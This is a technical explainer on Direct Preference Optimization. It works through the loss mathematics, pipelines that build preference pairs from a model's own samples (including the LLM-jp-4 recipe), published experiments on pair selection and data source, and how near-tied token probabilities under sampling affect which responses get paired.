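# Preference pairs sampled from a model's own outputs for Direct Preference Optimization, and the effect of near-tied token probabilities

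## What is a preference pair, and how does Direct Preference Optimization train on it?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the better response. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses numerically, then have the language model generate responses and adjust the model towards higher scores. DPO needs neither a reward model nor text generation during training. It fits the language model directly to the labelled comparisons, much as one would fit a classifier.

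Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use DPO and related algorithms because they are simple to run. Lambert also argues that the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. If he is right, the preference pairs deserve most of the attention.

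Developers create many preference pairs by sampling several responses from the model being trained and scoring them. At some points in a response, the model gives two possible continuations almost the same probability, so chance largely determines which response enters the data. The label on the resulting pair may or may not still carry information about quality, depending on how models generate text and what DPO computes from a pair.

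### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. This repeats until the rule picks a token that marks the end.

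Suppose the prompt is a school sum: pens cost £2 for three, so what do twelve cost? The response so far reads "Twelve pens make", and the vocabulary has shrunk to three tokens, "4", "four" and "six". Let their scores be 3, 2 and 0, the numbers that Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use for a toy vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score, so it returns "4" every time. (Ji and colleagues remark in a footnote that this presupposes some rule for breaking ties.) Sampling instead draws a token at random, and a temperature τ controls how strongly the draw leans towards high scores:

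$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(s(v)/\tau)}{\sum_{u}\exp(s(u)/\tau)}$$

Here s(v) is the score of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the leading token, and a temperature above 1 spreads it out.

Two further rules cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both rescale the surviving probabilities so that they sum to one. For the three tokens above, the rules give these chances:

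| Decoding rule | "4" | "four" | "six" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Temperature 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Temperature 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With p = 0.7 the token "4" passes the threshold alone, and the draw is random in name only.

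Holtzman and colleagues cut the tail to avoid incoherent text. Using GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters and is tiny by present standards, they found that searching for the most probable text led to repetitive loops, while sampling from the full distribution led to incoherence. They attributed the incoherence to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have a good deal of probability. They also objected to any fixed k because some contexts have hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one or two, whereas the size of a top-p set changes with the context.

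Anyone who wants two different responses to one prompt from one model needs some of this randomness, since greedy decoding should return the same text twice. And the randomness acts at every token. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

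$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, T its length in tokens, and y with the subscript "<t" the part of the response before position t. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of fifteen tokens, each with a probability of 0.45, has a log-probability of about −12, which is a probability of roughly six in a million. Even a typical response of ordinary length therefore has a very low probability.

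### The pair and its label

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response, usually written y_w (for "winning"), and a rejected response, usually written y_l (for "losing"). The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and is written π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters.

The scorer is whatever decides which response in a pair is preferred. In the original experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used human judgements for summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment classifier for film reviews. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO now rely on a strong language model to rate the outputs of other models. A reward model can do the same job more cheaply. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) confirms that pairs of one correct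 and one incorrect response fit the same mathematics as human preferences. Lambert also describes a cruder method, used for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, which labels responses by the size of the model that produced them. The chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

These scorers err in different ways, but they all give DPO the same kind of label. Lambert notes that judge models tend to prefer long answers and answers that resemble their own. A program that compares only final answers will pass a response that reaches £8 through two mistakes that cancel out.

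### From comparisons to a loss

To learn from comparisons, DPO needs an assumption about how quality relates to winning. It takes this from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which people also use to rate sports teams from their results. Give each response a reward r(x, y), a number for how good the response y is as an answer to the prompt x. The probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is then

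$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the same probability as rewards of 102 and 101, about 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%. A difference of 0.1 gives 52.5%, so the better response would lose almost half of its comparisons. Under this model, a label is therefore a noisy observation, and the noise is greatest when the two responses have similar rewards.

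The other ingredient is the aim of RLHF. RLHF looks for a policy with high average reward that stays near a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the language model, usually from just before preference training. A coefficient β sets the price of straying. Formally, the policy should maximise its average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between policy and reference model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

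$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy π* is the reference model with each response's probability raised or lowered according to the reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes these probabilities sum to one. It can't be computed in practice because it is a sum over every possible response.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Solved for the reward, it reads

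$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

so any policy implies a reward for every response, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the troublesome Z(x) cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

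Here h(y) is the policy's log-probability for a response minus the reference model's, and m is the implicit margin. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label under the policy's implied rewards. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

Some invented numbers for the pens show the calculation. The chosen response is "Twelve pens make 4 groups of three, so they cost £8", and the rejected one is "Twelve pens make six groups of two, so they cost £12". Partway through training, the log-probabilities might be:

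| Response | Policy | Reference model | Policy minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (£8) | −12.0 | −13.0 | +1.0 |
| Rejected (£12) | −11.5 | −11.0 | −0.5 |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. The implicit margin is then 0.1 × (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.15, its sigmoid is 0.537, and the loss is 0.621. Swapping the labels would flip the sign of the margin and give a loss of 0.771. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so the margin is zero for every pair and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

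The policy in this example still gives the wrong answer more probability than the right one, but training has cut the ratio from about 7.4 in the reference model to about 1.6. As *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) explains, a positive margin means only that the gap between the chosen and rejected responses has moved in the chosen response's favour relative to the reference model. It does not show that the policy would produce the chosen response more often than the rejected one.

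With β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues chose for summarisation, the log-probabilities in the example give a margin of 0.75 and a loss of 0.387. A larger β means that the same departure from the reference model produces a larger margin, so the policy can fit the preference label while moving less. For a margin of 2, the bracketed term in the formula must reach 20 when β is 0.1, but only 4 when β is 0.5.

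### What the loss leaves out

The DPO loss doesn't use the scorer's numbers. It is the same whether two responses were rated 9.1 and 2.0 or 9.1 and 9.0, because the data records only which one scored higher. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) states this formally for a scorer that adds two component scores with an adjustable weight. Changing the weight has no effect on the DPO loss unless it changes which responses make up the pairs. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They built one dataset by pairing the best translation with the worst, and another by pairing the two distinct translations with the closest scores, with the marginally higher one as the winner. The DPO loss treats the winner as clearly better in both datasets.

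The size of a DPO update depends on how badly the policy's current margin disagrees with the label, so Lambert's statement that DPO gives every pair equal weight needs a qualification. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates the consequence with two hypothetical pairs. In the first, the rewards differ by 10 and the policy is undecided. In the second, the rewards barely differ and the policy gives the labelled order a probability of only 8%. The second pair produces the larger update.

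The loss also sums over all the tokens of each response. Where two responses open with the same words, those words contribute the same amount to both log-probabilities and drop out of the margin, so "Twelve pens make" has no effect. From the first difference onwards everything counts: "4" and "six", but also "groups", "so they cost" and the full stop. No term singles out the token at which the responses parted, and a longer remainder contributes more terms. (SimPO, a variant of DPO that Lambert describes, averages over tokens instead.)

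If "four" scored 2.95 instead of 2 in the decoding example, "4" would have a probability of 50.0% and "four" 47.5% at temperature 1, and two independent draws would produce one of each nearly half the time. The two responses might then say the same thing and reach the same £8. A judge model that returns a decimal score would probably still rank one above the other, and Chen and colleagues point out that DPO has no way to record a tie. If "four" and "six" were nearly tied instead, the draw would be just as random, but it would separate a right answer from a wrong one, and the label would record a real difference. So when two responses differ because of a near-tied token, the label on them may or may not reflect a real difference.

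## How are pairs built from the model's own outputs, and does it matter that they are its own?

To build pairs from a model's own outputs, developers usually collect prompts, sample several responses to each from the model they are about to train, and score every response. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one. The developers then discard pairs that fail some filter and run DPO on the rest. Some repeat the process with the updated model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the conventional pipeline and notes that five samples per prompt already bring significant gains.

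Researchers call such pairs on-policy because both responses come from the policy, the model being trained. Pairs whose responses come from people or other models are off-policy. The term "on-policy" is slightly loose, since DPO keeps using the same responses as it updates the model. After the first update, the pairs come from an older version of the model.

### A recipe from 2026

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) documents one such pipeline in unusual detail. It covers two Japanese language models trained from scratch. One has 8.6 billion parameters, and the other has 32.1 billion but uses only 3.8 billion for each token. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the developers ran DPO and used no reinforcement learning. They built a separate set of pairs for each model.

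The developers drew most prompts at random from the fine-tuning data and added a set of safety prompts. For each prompt, they sampled four responses at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, settings that stay close to the model's own distribution. A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then scored every response in whole numbers, from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or from 1 to 5 for safety.

With four responses and so few possible scores, equal scores are common. When several responses shared the highest score, a random draw picked one of them as the chosen response. When several shared the lowest, a random draw picked up to two as rejected responses, which could yield two pairs. A helpfulness prompt also had to have a best score above 6 and a gap of at least 2 between best and worst. Some invented scores show the effect of these rules:

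| Scores of the four responses | Result |
|---|---|
| 9, 8, 6, 3 | One pair: the 9 over the 3 |
| 9, 9, 4, 4 | One of the 9s, at random, over each of the 4s |
| 9, 9, 9, 8 | No pair, because the gap is only 1 |
| 6, 6, 3, 2 | No pair, because the best score is too low |

For safety prompts, the best score had to be above 3 and a gap of 1 was enough. A last filter removed any pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This limits how much the policy can learn about length alone.

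This produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. The developers trained on them for two epochs with β = 0.5. The loss summed log-probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning these models write before they answer. But the judge's instructions emphasized the final answer, and the length filter compared only final answers, so the preference labels depended little on the reasoning.

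The number of pairs varied a good deal. One mathematics source gave the smaller model 5,000 pairs at its low reasoning setting but only 874 at its high setting. Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop. The model may have given four equally good answers more often when it reasoned for longer, which would leave no gap to pass the filter. The main benchmark comparisons are between finished models, so they don't show how much the DPO stage contributed.

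A minimum score gap removes exact ties, but equally good responses can still pass it. Suppose four responses are equally good, and the judge's scores for them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The gap between the highest and lowest scores then averages about 2.06 points, so many such prompts would pass a threshold of 2. With 200 such responses, the average gap would be about 5.5 points. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored responses selects for real differences in quality, but also for the judge's largest errors in each direction.

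### Why more samples can make worse pairs

Xiao and colleagues tested whether sampling more responses per prompt helps, as one would expect, since the best of 200 responses should be better than the best of five. They used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, testing an instruction-tuned version of each and a base version that they first fine-tuned themselves. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each, and scored the responses with a reward model called ArmoRM. They then trained on pairs made of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.

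They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, and all win rates below are length-controlled unless stated otherwise. The instruction-tuned Llama's win rate was 45.2% with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other models' win rates fluctuated or eventually declined.

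To look for a better pairing, they treated the rewards for each prompt as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. From 200 responses they picked seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These make 21 possible pairs, with the higher-scoring response as the chosen one. They built a dataset from each pairing and trained four models on each dataset, which produced 84 policies. In most cases, the best pairing used the response near μ + 2σ as chosen and the one near μ − 2σ as rejected.

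A further run on the instruction-tuned Llama, with 400 samples per prompt, shows the pattern. Its win rate before DPO was 23.8%.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest reward | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Results vary little when the rejected response scores between μ − 2σ and the mean, but they vary a lot outside that range. A rejected response that scores almost as well as the chosen one gives the poorest results, though still better than no DPO. Using the worst of 400 responses lowers results by seven points or more compared with using one at μ − 2σ.

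Xiao and colleagues use extreme value theory to explain the damage from the worst responses. The expected gap between the best and worst of n normal draws grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n). They put this gap into the logistic loss, which flattens for large gaps, so the gradient from such pairs shrinks. However, the gap is in the scorer's rewards, while the loss contains only the policy's implicit rewards, whose margin starts at zero for every pair. The explanation therefore also has to assume that the policy quickly learns to tell extreme pairs apart. This is plausible if the worst of 400 responses is obviously broken, and best-against-worst pairs did reach the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked. But the scorer's errors could also account for some of the decline, because sampling more responses produces more outlier scores that are wrong. The experiment does not separate the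 two causes.

Their rule is to take the best of all n responses as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. With this rule, performance rose for all four models as n went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama after 100. The worst of five is only a rough match for μ − 2σ, which they use it to approximate. For a normal distribution, the lowest of five draws averages μ − 1.16σ, and it takes between 25 and 30 draws for that average to reach μ − 2σ. In the table, rejected responses anywhere from μ − 2σ up to the mean do nearly as well, which may be why the rule still works.

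The gain is also modest for the amount of sampling it requires. The 49.1% in the table took 400 samples per prompt. Xiao and colleagues quote an earlier published result of 48.2% for ordinary DPO on the same model with five samples, though their own five-sample run reached 45.2%.

### What the best of N teaches

The decline raises a more basic question about what a model can learn from pairs that come from a ranking. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) answers it for reward models rather than for the policies that DPO produces. The loss has the same form, but uses a reward model's score in place of the policy's implied reward.

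In their simplest case, the chosen response is the best of N samples and the rejected response is a separate random sample. The reward that minimises the loss is then the logarithm of a ratio: how probable a response is as the winner among N samples, divided by how probable it is as a single sample. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than y. If each individual response is improbable, as responses of ordinary length are, the formula reduces to

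$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\,\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

The learned margin between two responses depends only on their ranks among the model's outputs. For a response at the 90th percentile and another at the median, the margin with N = 2 is log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59, which gives the first a 64% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. With N = 5, the margin is four times as large, 2.35, and the chance is 91%. These values are the same whether the first response is far better than the second or barely better. If half of a model's responses to a prompt are about equally good, the model will still learn to rank them by whatever small differences the scorer registers.

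Best-against-worst pairs are harder to analyse because the chosen and rejected responses come from the same group of N. A scorer that gives each response a fixed score always ranks the same two responses in the same order. A sufficiently flexible learner can then keep reducing the loss indefinitely by widening the margin, so no finite reward is optimal. Pukdee and colleagues show that, for a suitably bounded learner, the outcome approaches that of using independently drawn best and worst samples as N grows.

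Pukdee and colleagues also identify a drawback of large N. The learned margins grow in proportion to N, which makes the ordering of two responses easier to learn from few examples. But the comparisons concentrate on the best and worst responses, so the data contain little about the order of those in the middle. In a synthetic test, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values once there were 8,192 pairs or more, and it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points with 131,072 pairs. On real responses from Llama 3.1 8B, N = 2 did not overtake larger values. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 produced a reward model as accurate as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many sampled responses. They therefore recommend a large N where labels are scarce, as with human annotators, and a small N where an automatic judge makes labels cheap.

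### Differences worth learning and differences that are not

A higher score is rarely the only thing that sets the chosen response apart. It may also be more formal, or start with a greeting, and DPO raises the probability of all of it. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, distinguish desired differences, such as greater correctness, from noisy ones, such as a different tone or a difference in the wrong direction. They propose a measure of how much of the total difference is desired, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

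$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

In the numerator, r_w and r_l are the scorer's rewards for the chosen and rejected responses. In the denominator, e is the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair gets a high value if its responses differ clearly in reward but little in their tokens and log-probabilities.

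Huang and Goyal trained small models on datasets with different average DCRM and found a correlation of 0.59 between that average and the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was weaker for each component alone (0.43 for the reward margin, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability). They then built training pairs by choosing, from a pool of existing responses to each prompt, the two with the highest DCRM. For Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, trained on its own responses, this raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. For Llama 2 with seven billion, it made almost no difference (22.4% in both cases). Huang and Goyal suspect that Llama 2's responses to a prompt are too similar for the choice of pair to matter much. Without the reward margin in the formula, the win rate for Llama 2 fell to 14.8%, because the procedure then picks the two most similar responses.

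DCRM can be relatively high for almost identical responses even when their reward margin is tiny. Suppose two answers to the pens question differ only in "4" and "four", with probabilities of 50.0% and 47.5%, and their rewards differ by 0.001. The edit distance is 1, the log-probability difference is about 0.05, and the DCRM is about 0.00012. Two long answers with a substantial reward margin of 0.06, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 30 have a DCRM of about 0.000035, less than a third as high. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a margin of 0.001 is only scoring noise.

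### The model's own responses against those of others

Nothing described so far requires the responses to come from the model being trained. The main argument for using the model's own responses is that they contain the mistakes it actually makes. Making a rejected response less probable hardly changes the model's behaviour if the model would never write it. Tajwar and colleagues made this case in 2024 in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, summarise that paper as finding that methods with on-policy sampling generally do better in practice.

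Huang and Goyal's experiments allow a direct comparison. They trained the same two Llama models on pairs from the model itself, from Gemma 2 9B, from Mistral 7B, and from Gemma and Mistral together. The win rates were:

| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Both responses from the model itself | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Both from Mistral | 15.5% | 19.4% |
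| One from each, reward model decides | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| One from each, Gemma always chosen | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Llama 2 did much better when trained on its own responses, while the smaller model did slightly better with Gemma's. Pairs in which Gemma's response was always the chosen one were the least useful for both models, and left the smaller model worse than before training. When one source is always chosen, training consistently favours its habits over the other source's. For instance, Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the trained models picked up this habit. When both responses come from the same model, a random habit is equally likely to appear in either, so it becomes associated with the chosen responses only if the scorer favours it or something correlated with it.

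The table overstates the advantage of a single source, though, because the single-source pairs were the best and worst of five samples, whereas the mixed pairs were one unselected sample from each model. When Huang and Goyal used DCRM to select mixed pairs from several responses per model, the smaller Llama reached 24.5%, close to the 24.8% it reached with its own responses selected the same way. For Llama 2, the mixed pairs still did much worse, at 16.8%.

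### When a model's own responses are not good enough

Sun and colleagues found a clearer exception. They trained three models in two rounds and, in each round, used either the responses that come with UltraFeedback or fresh samples from the current model. One preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs, so the labelling rule did not change with the source. Sampling again from the updated model before a further round of training is known as iterative DPO, and the last row of their results is its purest form:

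| Source of responses | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then existing | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3, which had already gone through extensive post-training, did better with its own responses than with existing ones in every round. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, always did better with existing responses, although the differences were small. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, did best by a wide margin when it started with existing responses and then switched to its own.

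Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely produces a response that the scorer would rate highly, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it can produce good responses, its own samples become more useful. To tell the stages apart, they propose having the scorer compare the model's own responses with the existing ones and using whichever win more often. Before training, the model's own responses won 62% of these comparisons for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. The test was wrong for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's own responses then won 58% of the comparisons, but the existing responses led to the larger improvement.

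Sun and colleagues helped separate the origin of the responses from their quality by training Zephyr on samples from Llama 3, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, Llama's samples raised Zephyr's length-corrected win rate by 5.4 points and Zephyr's own samples raised it by 5.6, compared with 12.7 for the UltraFeedback responses. After a first round on UltraFeedback, Llama's samples added 8.6 points and Zephyr's own added 12.5. So at that stage, Zephyr's own responses had some benefit that their quality may not explain. That benefit disappears without the length correction, as the uncorrected win rates were 37.0% with Llama's samples and 36.9% with Zephyr's own.

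These models are small by 2026 standards, and the experiment used only one scorer and one benchmark. It still shows that the same method of building pairs can help one model and harm another.

### How much the chosen response matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response matters more than where the responses come from or how far apart they are in quality. They collected five responses to each prompt, mostly from existing datasets, and ranked them with a reward model. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the chosen response was always the best of the five, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected response went from second-best to worst. When the rejected response was always the worst, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response went from second-worst to best.

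These results agree with those of Xiao and colleagues more than the papers' conclusions suggest, although Xiao and colleagues found the rejected response crucial. They also found that the rejected response had little effect across the middle of the range. Their large drops in performance came from near-equal pairs and from the very worst of hundreds of samples. Pan and colleagues ranked only five responses, so their "worst" is far less extreme. Their chosen responses also cover a wider range of quality because they come from several models. Among samples from a single model, improving the chosen response can stop helping. With the rejected response at μ − 2σ, Xiao and colleagues got 50.7% from a chosen response at μ + 2σ and 49.1% from the highest-scoring one.

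Own responses can also supply only the rejected side. Pan and colleagues consider a form of online DPO, in which sampling continues during training instead of between rounds. The chosen responses are fixed and of high quality, and the current policy produces a new rejected response at every step. When β is small, the implicit margin stays near zero, and each update is close to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

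where the first term makes the chosen response more probable and the second makes the rejected one less so. Since the policy itself generates y_l, the second term averages to zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

To a first approximation, what remains is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. This approximation leaves out a weak pull towards the reference model. In the experiment, online DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback, and supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. On a second dataset, they reached 19.0% and 18.7%.

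In another test, Pan and colleagues found that a small share of the model's own responses helped. They replaced 10% of an existing dataset with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further improvement. They kept the share low because others had reported instability with larger shares, but the Llama 3 results above and the LLM-jp-4 recipe show that developers can also train entirely on a model's own responses.

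### Why the source can change the result at all

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, one set of rewards explains every comparison. With unlimited labels and enough overlap between comparisons, DPO would then reach the same policy regardless of where the responses came from, and their source would affect only how quickly it did so.

Without that assumption, the solution depends on which comparisons the data contain. Imagine three responses, A, B and C, and a judge who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time. No set of rewards fits all three results. If the data contain only the judge's comparisons of A with B and B with C, the best fit ranks A first and C last. If they contain only the same judge's comparisons of B with C and C with A, the best fit ranks B first and A last.

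Pan and colleagues derive a general formula that does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The scorer's rewards do not appear in the formula. They affect the policy only through how often each response is preferred or rejected in a pair, which depends on where the responses came from, how many there were, and which two the developers kept.

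The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the lower-reward response sometimes wins. The usual pipeline violates this assumption when the judge gives each response one fixed score, because it pairs the best response with the worst and the lower-scoring one never wins. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such data generally have no exact Bradley-Terry representation. How often two nearly equal responses are paired depends on how many responses developers sample per prompt (n) and the minimum score gap they require.

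## What happens in decoding when the most probable tokens are nearly tied?

Suppose a response to the pens question has reached "Twelve pens make 4 groups of three," and the model gives "so" a probability of 0.41 and "and" a probability of 0.39. Many unlikely tokens share the remaining 0.20. Greedy decoding picks "so" every time, as it would if the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.03. Sampling directly from these probabilities picks "and" 39% of the time in the first case and 3% of the time in the second.

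Dividing the scores by a temperature τ raises the ratio of any two probabilities to the power 1/τ. At temperature 0.7, the ratio of 0.41 to 0.39 goes from 1.05 to 1.07. Leaving the unlikely tokens aside, the draw picks "so" about 52% of the time and "and" about 48%. Two independent samples then make the same choice with a probability of

$$0.518^2 + 0.482^2 \approx 0.50$$

If a response has ten positions where two tokens are nearly tied, and no other uncertainty, two samples agree at all ten about once in a thousand times. Half of all pairs diverge at the first of these positions, and seven in eight have diverged by the third.

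When the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, sampling at temperature 0.7 splits 99.3% to 0.7% between them. Two samples agree at all ten such positions 87% of the time, and they become more likely than not to differ at least once only after 49 positions.

Lowering the temperature does little to reduce the randomness between nearly tied tokens. At temperature 0.1, the token with a probability of 0.03 is practically never sampled, but "and" is still sampled instead of "so" 38% of the time. The temperature has to fall to about 0.01 before "so" is chosen over "and" 99% of the time. A developer who lowers the temperature to avoid odd tokens therefore keeps most of the randomness at near-ties.

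The probabilities at a near-tie do not show whether the two samples will go on to differ in substance or only in wording.

### Measuring how close two tokens are

The simplest measure of a near-tie is the top-two gap, the probability of the most probable token minus that of the runner-up. Another is the ratio of the two probabilities. The scores that enter the softmax are called logits, and the logarithm of the ratio equals the difference between the two tokens' logits. At temperature 1, the two measures are related by

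$$p_1 - p_2 = (p_1 + p_2)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}\right)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities and s₁ and s₂ the logits. The gap can therefore be small because the two tokens are close to each other, or because neither has much probability.

Token entropy describes the whole distribution instead of the top two tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. The invented distributions in the table show how the measures disagree. The last column gives the chance that two independent draws at temperature 1 pick different tokens.

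| Top two tokens | Other tokens | Top-two gap | Difference in logits | Entropy | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41, 0.39 | 20 at 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 68% |
| 0.04, 0.03 | 93 at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 4.52 | 99% |
| 0.50, 0.30 | 20 at 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.63 | 66% |
| 0.50, 0.50 | None | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.90, 0.003 | 31 more at 0.003 | 0.90 | 5.66 | 0.67 | 19% |
| 0.95, 0.03 | 2 at 0.01 | 0.92 | 3.46 | 0.25 | 10% |

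The flat distribution, whose top two tokens have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.03, has a smaller gap than the one with 0.41 and 0.39. But its top token is a third more probable than the second, and together they account for only 7% of draws. Two samples will almost certainly differ there, usually by picking tokens outside the top two. The gap between 0.50 and 0.30 is ten times the gap between 0.41 and 0.39, but two samples differ almost as often, and sampling still picks the second token 30% of the time. A rule that selects gaps below 0.05 would include the flat distribution and miss the one with 0.50 and 0.30. At least one method of generating preference pairs uses such a rule.

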